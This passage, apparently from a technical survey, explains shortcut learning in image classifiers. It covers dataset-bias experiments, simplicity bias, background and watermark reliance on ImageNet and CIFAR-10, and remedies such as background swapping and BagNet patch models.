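1. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels.
2. The datasets contain predictive patterns that nobody intended.
3. Those patterns also hold in the test images.
4. Networks often settle on the simpler of two predictive patterns.
5. A high score therefore does not show that a network learned the intended rule.

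What a network learns depends on its design and on how researchers alter the training pictures, as well as on the data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the location shortcut with the stars and moons. Similarly, if researchers recolour every training picture at random, colour stops predicting the label. Training therefore rewards predictive patterns that the network can detect and that such alterations leave intact. Backgrounds usually meet both conditions, because a filter that responds to waves works anywhere in the picture, and flipping a photograph of a ship leaves the sea in place.

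### Datasets have recognisable signatures

Antonio Torralba, one of the creators of Tiny Images, and Alexei Efros looked for unintended patterns in datasets by training a classifier to name the dataset a picture came from (*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, 2011). They used 1,000 training pictures from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet and Tiny Images. If all 12 had been fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could only have guessed, and would have been right about 8% of the time. It was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy was still improving as they added training pictures.

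Much of this reflects the datasets' different aims, since some were collections of street scenes and others of single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars cropped from the pictures of five datasets. The classifier identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset showed cars mostly from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

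*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with modern networks and much larger collections. Its main test used a million training pictures each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both captioned web images).

| Experiment | Datasets | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torralba and Efros, whole pictures | 12 | 39% | 8% |
| Torralba and Efros, cropped cars | 5 | 61% | 20% |
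| Liu and He, YFCC, CC and DataComp | 3 | 84.7% | 33.3% |
| Liu and He, YFCC, CC and ImageNet | 3 | 92.7% | 33.3% |
| Liu and He, all datasets | 6 | 69.2% | 16.7% |

Twenty volunteers with a machine learning background averaged 45.4% on the main test, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. Liu and He also ran a control with three fake "datasets" drawn at random from YFCC. With few enough pictures, the network overfitted. It memorised which picture belonged to which dataset and scored 100% in training, but it scored about 33% on new pictures. The real datasets, by contrast, differed in ways that carried over to new pictures.

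It is less clear what the network had detected. Liu and He added noise, blur or colour changes to the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that low-level traces, such as those left by image compression, were not the main factor. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. Pictures in the three collections have different original sizes, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces of those sizes. Shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it lowered their networks' accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. The networks also assigned 75–83% of a set of meaningless 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the pictures by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

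They conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than Liu and He's figures suggest. Resizing traces clearly matter, but the evidence doesn't show that the content differences are negligible. Accuracy stayed at about twice the chance level even after the extra shrinking, which also destroys detail. Grouping finds the largest divisions among the pictures, which may follow subject matter even if the datasets differ within each subject, but a simple classifier trained on the same content features with dataset labels reached 67%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports, for example, that YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, while CC and DataComp contain more digital graphics.

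These experiments show differences between datasets, but the argument needs patterns that predict the class within one dataset. The way CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were made gives some reason to expect such patterns. A single student went through the candidate images for each CIFAR-10 class, and each ImageNet class came from its own set of searches. Each class is therefore a small collection that could easily have its own distinctive patterns. Finding out whether it does requires direct measurement, for example by changing the backgrounds and seeing how accuracy responds.

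### The same patterns appear in the test images

The makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet each collected their training and test images in the same way, so the third step holds for both datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test images in other datasets often share the spurious correlations of the training images.

Successful prediction on new pictures doesn't establish that a pattern belongs to the objects in them. Lens flare, for example, can be useful for prediction, but it is an artefact of the camera. Some people would still call a pattern knowledge if it keeps predicting correctly on new pictures, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner takes a related objection seriously. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that overfitting can't explain certain predictive patterns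 that people cannot see, because those patterns help to label new natural images.

Buckner compares the problem to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every green emerald found before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Likewise, every training and test picture of the stars and moons fits both the shape rule and the location rule, so collecting more pictures of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

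### Networks often prefer the simpler pattern

Standard training tends to find simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strong this bias can be by joining pictures from CIFAR-10 to pictures from MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits. Every image in one class combined a zero with an automobile, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. A network could learn the task from either half. GoogLeNet, a standard convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy using only the vehicles.

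Shah and colleagues trained GoogLeNet and three other standard networks on the joined images, and all four scored 100%. To find out which half the networks used, they replaced one half of each test image with the matching half of a randomly chosen image, so that it no longer predicted the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the digits but stayed at 100% when they replaced the vehicles. Replacing the vehicles also left the networks' output scores essentially the same, which showed that the networks relied only on the digits.

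This did not lower their accuracy on the test set, because the digits were perfectly reliable. In another experiment, on artificial data, Shah and colleagues found that adding a simple feature made the networks less accurate, even on new data from the same source. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. One feature needed a single straight boundary but could give at most 95% accuracy, while the others needed six pieces each and predicted the label perfectly. The networks reached 100% without the simple feature, but when it was added they relied on it alone and scored about 95%. An extensive search over training settings didn't fix this.

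In the ship-and-truck example, the network relies on the background because it is the better predictor. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the simple feature even though it was the worse predictor. Steinmann and colleagues list both predictive power and simplicity as causes of shortcut learning, and add that models sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the relevant features.

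Images that join trucks to digits are artificial, and Shah and colleagues present their wider claims as conjecture. Later results on the same kind of data are mixed. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used ten classes and found that the reliance on digits persisted with longer training. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes an addition to the training objective that pushes a network to use the CIFAR-10 half as well, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that use it. The preference for digits is strong under standard training, but it isn't a fixed property of neural networks.

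The amount of training data also affects which regularities a network exploits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and how well the rule predicts the data. With more data, better predictions can outweigh the added length, so a learner should move from simple shortcuts to complex features. The paper's networks made this shift on a partly artificial benchmark. But more data doesn't always help, because some complex patterns are also unreliable cues from the surroundings.

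Simplicity bias is often helpful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a large body of work linking it to success on new data. The bias causes trouble only when an unintended pattern is simpler than the intended one. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears, where colour works except on polar bears. The argument doesn't depend on simplicity bias, because the background rule in the ship-and-truck example wins without it.

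### What a high score can rule out

A high score is compatible with an unintended rule, but it doesn't show whether any particular network uses one. A score can also rule out some explanations. If the background predicts the correct label for 95% of images, a network that scores 99% must be using something else as well. The best CIFAR-10 models score about 99.5%, which a single imperfect cue is unlikely to explain. Many weak regularities together could produce such a score, as could a mixture of object and background evidence.

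Geirhos and colleagues propose a default for such cases, adapted from Morgan's Canon, a principle in animal psychology. They suggest that researchers not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but showing that the network took a shortcut requires a test where the intended and unintended rules give different answers.

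### Boats, leopards and blurred objects

Torralba and Efros ask how a classifier could learn to look at the boat when every boat in the dataset is on water. The correlation is spurious by Steinmann and colleagues' definition, because water isn't part of a boat. A classifier that relies on it will also fail to recognise a boat on a trailer, so its rule is a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition. The pattern is hardly an artefact, though, because boats usually are on water.

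Torralba and Efros suggest adding many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. CIFAR-10 has no class for such pictures, and each picture it does contain shows an object from one of its ten classes, so calling an empty sea a ship never lowers a classifier's score.

A leopard's coat is harder to classify. The coat is part of the animal and relevant to identifying it, so on a strict reading of Steinmann and colleagues, a classifier that relies on it uses no spurious correlation and takes no shortcut. Yet a classifier that uses only the coat may label a leopard-print cushion "leopard". Geirhos and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. They say texture is a real attribute of an object, but the networks treat it as the whole definition. The behavioural definition fits these cases better because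 a rule can count as a shortcut if it leaves out other relevant features. Under that definition, not every use of the coat is a shortcut, since a person who glimpses a spotted flank through leaves will also say "leopard" and usually be right.

In other pictures the object is too blurred to identify without its surroundings. At 32 by 32 pixels, a grey smudge might be a ship or an airplane, and the only useful clue may be whether the blue around it is sea or sky. If shape indicates the right class only half the time in such pictures, which is no better than guessing between the two, and the background indicates it 95% of the time, any sensible rule uses the background. Doing so should not count as a shortcut. People also use context. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects faster in their expected settings, though missing context affected them much less than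 it affects networks.

The same reliance on the background would be a fault in a sharp picture of a ship in dry dock. A fair test is therefore to take pictures in which the object is clear, change the background and check whether the model's label changes.

Even then, people have to decide what they want the classifier to do. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet picture of an angler holding up a tench. The list of classes includes "tench" but neither "angler" nor "person", so only the pixels showing the fish count as relevant, although the picture is just as much about the catch. They also observe that researchers rarely specify which new pictures a rule should work on, and no rule can work on all of them. The sea around a grey smudge is good evidence of a ship for someone sorting ordinary holiday photographs, but relying on it is a shortcut if the classifier has to recognise ships anywhere,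 including on land.

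## Backgrounds, watermarks and accompanying objects

Many ImageNet pictures contain context cues, which are visible evidence for the label outside the labelled object, such as its background or a nearby object. To test whether a network relies on these cues, researchers have to change the surroundings but not the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Later studies searched ImageNet class by class and found more specific cues, including a watermark, bird feeders and jets of water.

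### Cutting objects out of photographs

Cutting an object out of a picture requires knowing where it is, but ImageNet has bounding boxes, rectangles that annotators drew around the objects, for only some of its pictures. There were too few boxes to test the original classes separately, so Xiao and colleagues merged 370 classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class. With nine classes, random guessing scores 11%.

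They then made seven altered versions of it:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle over the whole box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box covered with copies of a strip of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Blacked out along its outline | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random picture of a random class |
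| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random picture of the next class on the list |

The GrabCut algorithm traced the objects' outlines, and the researchers checked the test images by hand and discarded those with bad cutouts. They filled the hole left by each object with a copied strip of the same background. They avoided using neural networks to fill the holes because such a network may have learned to fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

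Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, and either could lower accuracy. Mixed-Same pictures have the same flaws, but their backgrounds still suit the label. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured reliance on backgrounds by comparing the two pasted versions:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

### What happens when the background changes

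Backgrounds alone carry a good deal of information. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained only on background pictures scored about 40–50%, both on new background pictures and on complete photographs. A little of this could come from the size of the box that hides the object, since bigger animals need bigger boxes. A network trained on objects against black instead of real backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background pictures. But complete photographs have no such boxes, so most of the 40–50% must come from the backgrounds.

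A network trained on backgrounds has nothing else to go on. The background gap shows whether networks use backgrounds when they could use the object. Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet and five trained on an enlarged ImageNet-9, which adds pictures without boxes. The gap was 6–14 percentage points for the first group and 13–22 for the second. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, was in both groups:

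| ResNet-50 trained on | Complete photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| Enlarged ImageNet-9 | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |

Nobody knows why training on all of ImageNet makes networks less dependent on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues suspected that having to distinguish many similar classes forces a network to rely on the object, but when they trained on 144 classes instead of nine, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. Using more training images of the same nine classes hardly changed it.

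Only the ImageNet row bears on ordinary ImageNet scores. That network still labelled about three-quarters of the objects correctly on random backgrounds, and it did only a little better than guessing when the object was hidden. Backgrounds therefore contribute to its accuracy but can't account for most of it. Because the test has only nine broad classes, it can't show whether backgrounds help the network tell one kind of terrier or fish from another.

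The gap also combines two effects, the loss of a helpful background and the addition of a misleading one. The ResNet-50 trained on the enlarged ImageNet-9 scored 84.1% on objects against a black background, about six points below its score with same-class backgrounds and more than eight above its score with random ones. This split is rough because a plain black background is itself unusual, but it suggests that misleading backgrounds reduce this network's accuracy at least as much as the loss of helpful ones.

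Carefully chosen backgrounds cause far more mistakes. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network name the background's class. One background taken from an insect picture made it label 52% of the non-insect objects "insect". The 87.5% figure counts an object if even one of many backgrounds fools the network, so it describes the worst case and is a poor guide to ordinary photographs. The background seemed to cause a mistake in only about 3% of the unaltered pictures.

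Xiao and colleagues also estimated how many pictures a network gets right only because of the background. Their network labelled about 35% of the photographs correctly when they were complete but incorrectly when the same object was on a random background. This figure is probably too high for ImageNet networks in general, because the network was trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 and had a gap of 20 points. It also lost 12 points when the new background came from the right class, so the pasting itself must have caused some of the 35%.

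Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that people use context too, but argue that networks appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures. They didn't test this directly by showing people the pasted pictures. Context helps people identify a blurred object, but that doesn't justify a network classifying a clearly visible dog as an insect.

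### Whether better networks rely on backgrounds more

The best ImageNet networks are also the best at using backgrounds, as we would expect if competition on the benchmark rewards it. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) hid the objects in test pictures and found that more powerful networks made more use of the backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues saw the same trend in their background-only pictures. Of their five ImageNet networks, the least accurate (67.9% top-1) scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and the most accurate (80.0%) scored 20.6%.

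But the better networks were also harder to mislead. The background gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate network and 7.8 for the most accurate. The two findings are compatible because a better network extracts more evidence from both the background and the object. If the evidence from the object grows faster, a misleading background will change the prediction less often.

The trend is loose, since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap of the five, 6.0 points, while a network with almost the same ImageNet accuracy had a gap of 11.9. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, later measured the gap for newer networks, including a large vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images from outside ImageNet. It reached 88.1% accuracy with a gap of 2.9 points when its developers then trained the whole network on ImageNet, and 85.1% with a gap of 7.3 when they trained only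 its last layer. A network can therefore be highly accurate and rely little on backgrounds, but that reliance depends on how the network is trained as well as how accurate it is.

### Background colour in CIFAR-10

In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that background colour alone is enough for high accuracy on CIFAR-10. They reason that grass or sky may identify the class when there are only ten, whereas 1,000 classes require features of the object. They cite *Better May Not Be Fairer* by Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022) as evidence.

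Chiu and colleagues sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures by the main colour behind the object (green, grey, blue, white, black, brown, red or other) and checked whether an ordinary network did better on some colours than on others. They did not train a classifier on background colour. One person assigned the colours, and two others who checked 500 pictures agreed with 91.8% of the labels.

In their counts, background colour is related to class, since 711 of the 1,000 ships and 609 of the 1,000 airplanes are on blue, while 604 deer and 493 horses are on green. But a colour rarely identifies a single class. The best rule using only these colour labels picks the most common class for each colour, such as "ship" for blue, "deer" for green and "cat" for brown. It gets 2,296 pictures right, or 23%, which is more than twice the 10% expected from guessing but far below the 95% that Chiu and colleagues'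 network reached. A network given the actual background can also use shades, textures and the line where sea meets sky. Its accuracy without the object could therefore be well above 23%, but we can't tell from the colour counts by how much.

What Chiu and colleagues did measure was how unevenly the network performed. Within each class, they computed a weighted standard deviation of its accuracy across colours:

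$$\sigma_w = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-\bar{s})^2}{\sum_i w_i - 1}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the accuracy on pictures with background colour $i$, $w_i$ is a weight based on the number of such pictures, and $\bar{s}$ is the weighted average accuracy. The square root of the mean of $\sigma_w^2$ over the ten classes was 2.24 percentage points for a standard network.

Some of that spread is bound to be luck. If colour made no difference at all, and a network got 95% of pictures right in every group, eight groups in a class of 1,000 would still be expected to differ by about

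$$\sqrt{\frac{7 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{999}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

The measured spread is larger than this, so the network is probably less accurate on some background colours than others, but the effect is small. Chiu and colleagues' charts make it look larger because they show the worst colour for each class, and some of those groups are tiny. One mistake lowers accuracy by 14 points for the seven airplanes on black and by 25 points for the four deer on red. Lower accuracy on one colour doesn't prove that the network uses colour as a cue, since dark pictures, for example, may be harder to make out.

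### The watermark on cartons

A link between a watermark and an object is purely an artefact of the dataset, unlike the link between ships and water. Li and colleagues noticed that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a line of Chinese text across the middle, naming a carton factory or somebody to contact there. Heat maps of a ResNet-50 indicated that it was using this text to recognise cartons.

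ImageNet-W tests whether networks rely on watermarks. It is a copy of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with a transparent watermark over the centre of each. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", though networks respond to such text whatever it says. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% with the watermark, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, meaning it classified 20 more of the 50 carton pictures correctly.

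The rise in the average probability that the network assigned to "carton" is better evidence that it associates the text with cartons than the fall in accuracy is. That probability rose by only 7.6 points, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so many of the new wrong answers were probably something other than "carton". Text across the middle of a picture also hides and distorts the object, which should make cartons harder to recognise too, unless the network takes the text as a sign of a carton.

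All the networks that Li and colleagues tested showed the same pattern, with an average gain of 26.7 points on cartons. The networks included versions of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web pictures instead of ImageNet's labels. CLIP's gain of 12 to 16 points amounts to only six to eight pictures, but one of the web collections used to train it also contains watermarked cartons, which could plausibly explain the gain.

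The watermark doesn't raise ImageNet scores, because none of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. A network that relies on it probably loses points, and ResNet-50 gets only 48% of these pictures right, compared with 76% for all classes. The usual argument against high scores doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the regularities in the training pictures recur in the test pictures.

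### Bird feeders, graffiti and water jets

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues of this kind. They started from the way a network computes its score for a class. Its last layer multiplies each of its internal features $\phi_j(x)$ by a weight $w_{kj}$ for class $k$, then adds up the results and a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

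Different terms in this sum are large for different training pictures of the same class. Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which data vary, to rewrite the sum as contributions from separate components, each tied to a different subgroup of pictures. In the hummingbird class, one component responded to bird feeders. Feeders are visible in about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%.

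For each class, a researcher looked at ten components. Each came with the five training pictures that activated it most and an artificial picture, made by adjusting the pixels of a plain grey image to activate the component more strongly. The researcher marked a component if the pictures consistently showed something other than the labelled object. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, the catalogue contained 322 features in 230 classes.

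Finding a feeder in the network's calculations doesn't prove that it changes any labels, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti on walls as freight cars, eucalyptus leaves as koalas and jets of water as fireboats. Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful if it is enough by itself to produce the label. They don't object to a feeder merely raising a network's confidence in the label "hummingbird", because people also use context this way.

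Some of these mistakes are understandable because no label fits the image. ImageNet has no class for graffiti, so "freight car" may be as good as any of the 1,000 labels for a painted wall. But the networks also labeled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the classes.

Cues like the feeder mostly don't affect the benchmark score, because the validation set has few pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. The water jet can lower the score, because fountains also have jets and the networks label many fountains as fireboats. In a few classes, a cue raises the score. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that the usual cropping of test pictures often removes the object entirely in classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", so a network has to use the surroundings to classify the picture correctly.

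They also assembled a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. A network's score is the probability that it assigns the class higher confidence for a genuine picture of the class than for a picture showing only the cue. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means the network can't tell them apart. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on the 1,000-class set and 0.910 when first trained on the full ImageNet collection. That collection has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so the network had been trained to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. Each photograph had to fool at least two of four networks to be included, so the scores are useful for comparing networks but don't indicate how often such mistakes happen in practice.

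### Small objects, single patches and odd angles

How much a network relies on the background also depends on how the photographer framed the object. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) used ImageNet pictures to build a test set that varies the background and the object's size and position. Most networks relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre, which makes sense because a small object provides less evidence. In the average ImageNet competition class, the labelled object fills more than a third of the picture, so the benchmark mostly tests networks when they need the background least. Fatima and colleagues also found that existing remedies for unwanted cues don't account for size and position, so they help little in the hardest cases.

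Vision transformers allow a different kind of measurement, because they still work when one of a picture's patches is missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed the 196 patches of a picture one at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the right label fell. If $\hat{y}$ is its confidence in the complete picture and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ its confidence without patch $k$, the influence of the patch is

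$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

They then divided the average influence of the patches outside the bounding box by the average influence of those inside. A ratio above 1 means that an average patch of the surroundings matters more than an average patch of the object. The method needs no pasting or blacking out, so it avoids the artificial edges that complicated the earlier experiments.

Kang and colleagues found that two transformers of the same design can differ greatly in how much they use an object's surroundings, depending on how they were trained. In some ImageNet classes, there were many pictures for which every network tested relied strongly on cues outside the object's bounding box, and watermarks were among the common cues. The method probably misses some reliance on large, uniform backgrounds. If grass covers a hundred patches, removing one leaves 99 with the same information,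 so each patch will seem unimportant even if the network depends on the grass.

Researchers can also take new photographs instead of editing existing ones, as Andrei Barbu and colleagues did in 2019 for ObjectNet, a test set with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Xiao and colleagues describe its pictures as objects from ImageNet classes in front of unconventional backgrounds and in unfamiliar orientations, and report that accuracy drops significantly on it. The interpretation of this drop is disputed. Rough edges can't explain it, because the photographs are real. But a network may fail to recognize a chair lying on its side in a bathroom for at least two reasons: it relies on a dining-room background, or its training images didn't show chairs from below. The second is also a weakness, but it is unrelated to context. The total drop therefore doesn't measure reliance on backgrounds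 alone, which the comparison of Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was designed to isolate.

### Training on swapped backgrounds

The most direct remedy is to make the background useless during training. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with random backgrounds and compared it with networks trained on other versions of the same pictures:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on original photographs | On same-class backgrounds | On random backgrounds |
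|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Pasted, same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Pasted, random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 18 points and almost closed the background gap. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by nearly 13 points, which would look very bad on a leaderboard. Most of that loss seems to come from training on crudely edited pictures, and only about two points from losing the background as a cue. A network trained on pasted pictures whose backgrounds still matched the label, shown in the middle row, lost 11 points.

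In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automated the replacement of image backgrounds so that classifiers would rely on them less. They hand-labelled the patches of a few hundred pictures to train a small network that separates objects from backgrounds. A second network filled the holes left by the removed objects, and a program then pasted the objects onto the repaired backgrounds at random during training.

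One experiment tested background swapping on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, after removing every training picture of a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. Accuracy was measured on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training scored 33.4%, and the best earlier method, which needs an exact outline of every bird, scored 79.1%. Background swapping scored 13.1 points higher than that. Large general-purpose models did not solve the problem. The chatbot-style model Qwen3-VL scored 70.6%, even though it was instructed to ignore the background.

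Roder and Schweighofer didn't use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are misleading, so a network gains by ignoring them. In test pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the background usually suggests the correct label, so the method might still lower a network's accuracy somewhat, and someone competing for the top score would have little reason to use it.

Another approach corrects a trained network without retraining it. SpuFix, a method by Neuhaus and colleagues, cancels a catalogued component whenever it would raise the score of its class, so a feeder no longer raises the score for "hummingbird". This improved the Spurious ImageNet score of their own network from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. They consider that loss partly a good sign, because some of the lost answers had been right only because of the surroundings. For ConvNeXt-L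 the improvement was much smaller, from 0.803 to 0.819, and accuracy stayed at 84.8%.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

All these remedies target particular cues, and Li and colleagues found that a remedy for one cue may make a network rely more on another. They demonstrated this with UrbanCars, an artificial dataset whose task is to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a background (an alley or a forest road, for example) and an accompanying object (a fire hydrant or a cow). In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

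The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues are wrong. The corrected networks were trained with group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group of pictures the network handles worst. It needs labels identifying which cue each picture contains.

| Cues that the method had labels for | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
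| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Accompanying object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the harm done by a misleading object, and correcting for the object alone doubled the harm done by a misleading background. In the first case, the method gives extra weight to cars in unusual places, so the background is no longer a reliable cue, but the cow or hydrant still indicates the correct class 95% of the time. That cue is easy to learn, so the network comes to rely on it before it learns much more about cars.

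Some methods avoid the need for such labels by guessing the unwanted cue from what a network learns first. These failed too, because the network learned the cues at different times. After one pass through the training pictures, its answers agreed with the background 83% of the time and with the accompanying object 61% of the time. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. Methods that relied on the first pass corrected for the background but increased the dependence on objects, while those that relied on the second did the opposite.

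The evidence for this trade-off is weaker on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered backgrounds, the background gap fell from 5.2 to 4.7 points, while the gain from a watermark on the carton class rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. Altering textures, another kind of cue, had the same small side effect. These differences could easily be due to chance, whereas those on UrbanCars are far too large for that. But Li and colleagues built UrbanCars with two equally strong cues, and few ImageNet classes are likely to have cues so evenly balanced.

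Their remedy is to train a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, plus a small classifier that estimates which kind a new picture contains and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars this reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were wrong from 69.2 to 5.9 points. On ImageNet it reduced the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 10 points and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8, while lowering accuracy by 0.1 points.

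The method works only for cues that somebody has already identified, and the lists are incomplete. Neuhaus and colleagues' catalogue lists only graffiti for freight cars. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, examined a classifier trained on ImageNet's freight cars and passenger cars. They generated copies of photographs with one feature changed at a time and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. They found graffiti again, as well as a cue missing from the catalogue, a central view down a receding railway track.

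## Texture, small patches and shape

A classifier can take shortcuts on the labelled object itself, as well as on backgrounds and watermarks. It might recognise an elephant by its wrinkled skin and ignore the animal's shape. Whether ImageNet allows a program to score well from small pieces of surface detail alone is a separate question from whether ordinary networks do so, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the other. Nearly all the evidence concerns ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and have little surface detail.

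### Scoring well from small patches

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge took up the question about the dataset in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). They started from a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its three-by-three filters with filters that cover a single position, so that information could not spread far across the picture. The resulting networks, called BagNets, score each small patch separately for all 1,000 classes and then average the scores:

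$$f_k(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} e_k(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the picture's $P$ overlapping patches, and $e_k(x_p)$ is the evidence it provides for class $k$. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the arrangement of the patches has no effect on the answer. A BagNet can use the presence of a beak and feathers, but not the beak's position at the front of the head.

| Patch width | Share of a 224-pixel picture | Top-5 accuracy |
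|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | about 70% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | about 80% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | about 88% |
| Whole picture (ordinary ResNet-50) | 100% | about 93% |

Random guessing would score 0.5% on top-5 accuracy. With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet does about as well as a single network of AlexNet's design, so a program could have come close to AlexNet's 2012 result without relating one part of an object to another. Most of the ImageNet score is available without using how parts are arranged, though arrangement still helps. The ordinary ResNet-50 makes about seven top-5 errors per 100 pictures, while the best BagNet makes about 12.

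A patch can contain more than texture. If the labelled object fills 36% of the picture, as in the average competition class, a 33-pixel patch covers about a sixteenth of the object, enough to show an eye or a wheel hub. Other patches show only grass or water. BagNets therefore show that local evidence of all kinds is nearly sufficient for classification, but not how much of that evidence is texture.

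Brendel and Bethge also tested an ordinary convolutional network, VGG-16. They scrambled photographs with a program that keeps local features but not their arrangement, and the network's top-5 accuracy fell only from about 90% to 79%. This suggests VGG-16 also gets much of its score from local evidence. However, the program used features from a VGG network to determine what to keep, so it may have preserved exactly the information VGG-16 uses.

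### An elephant's skin on a cat

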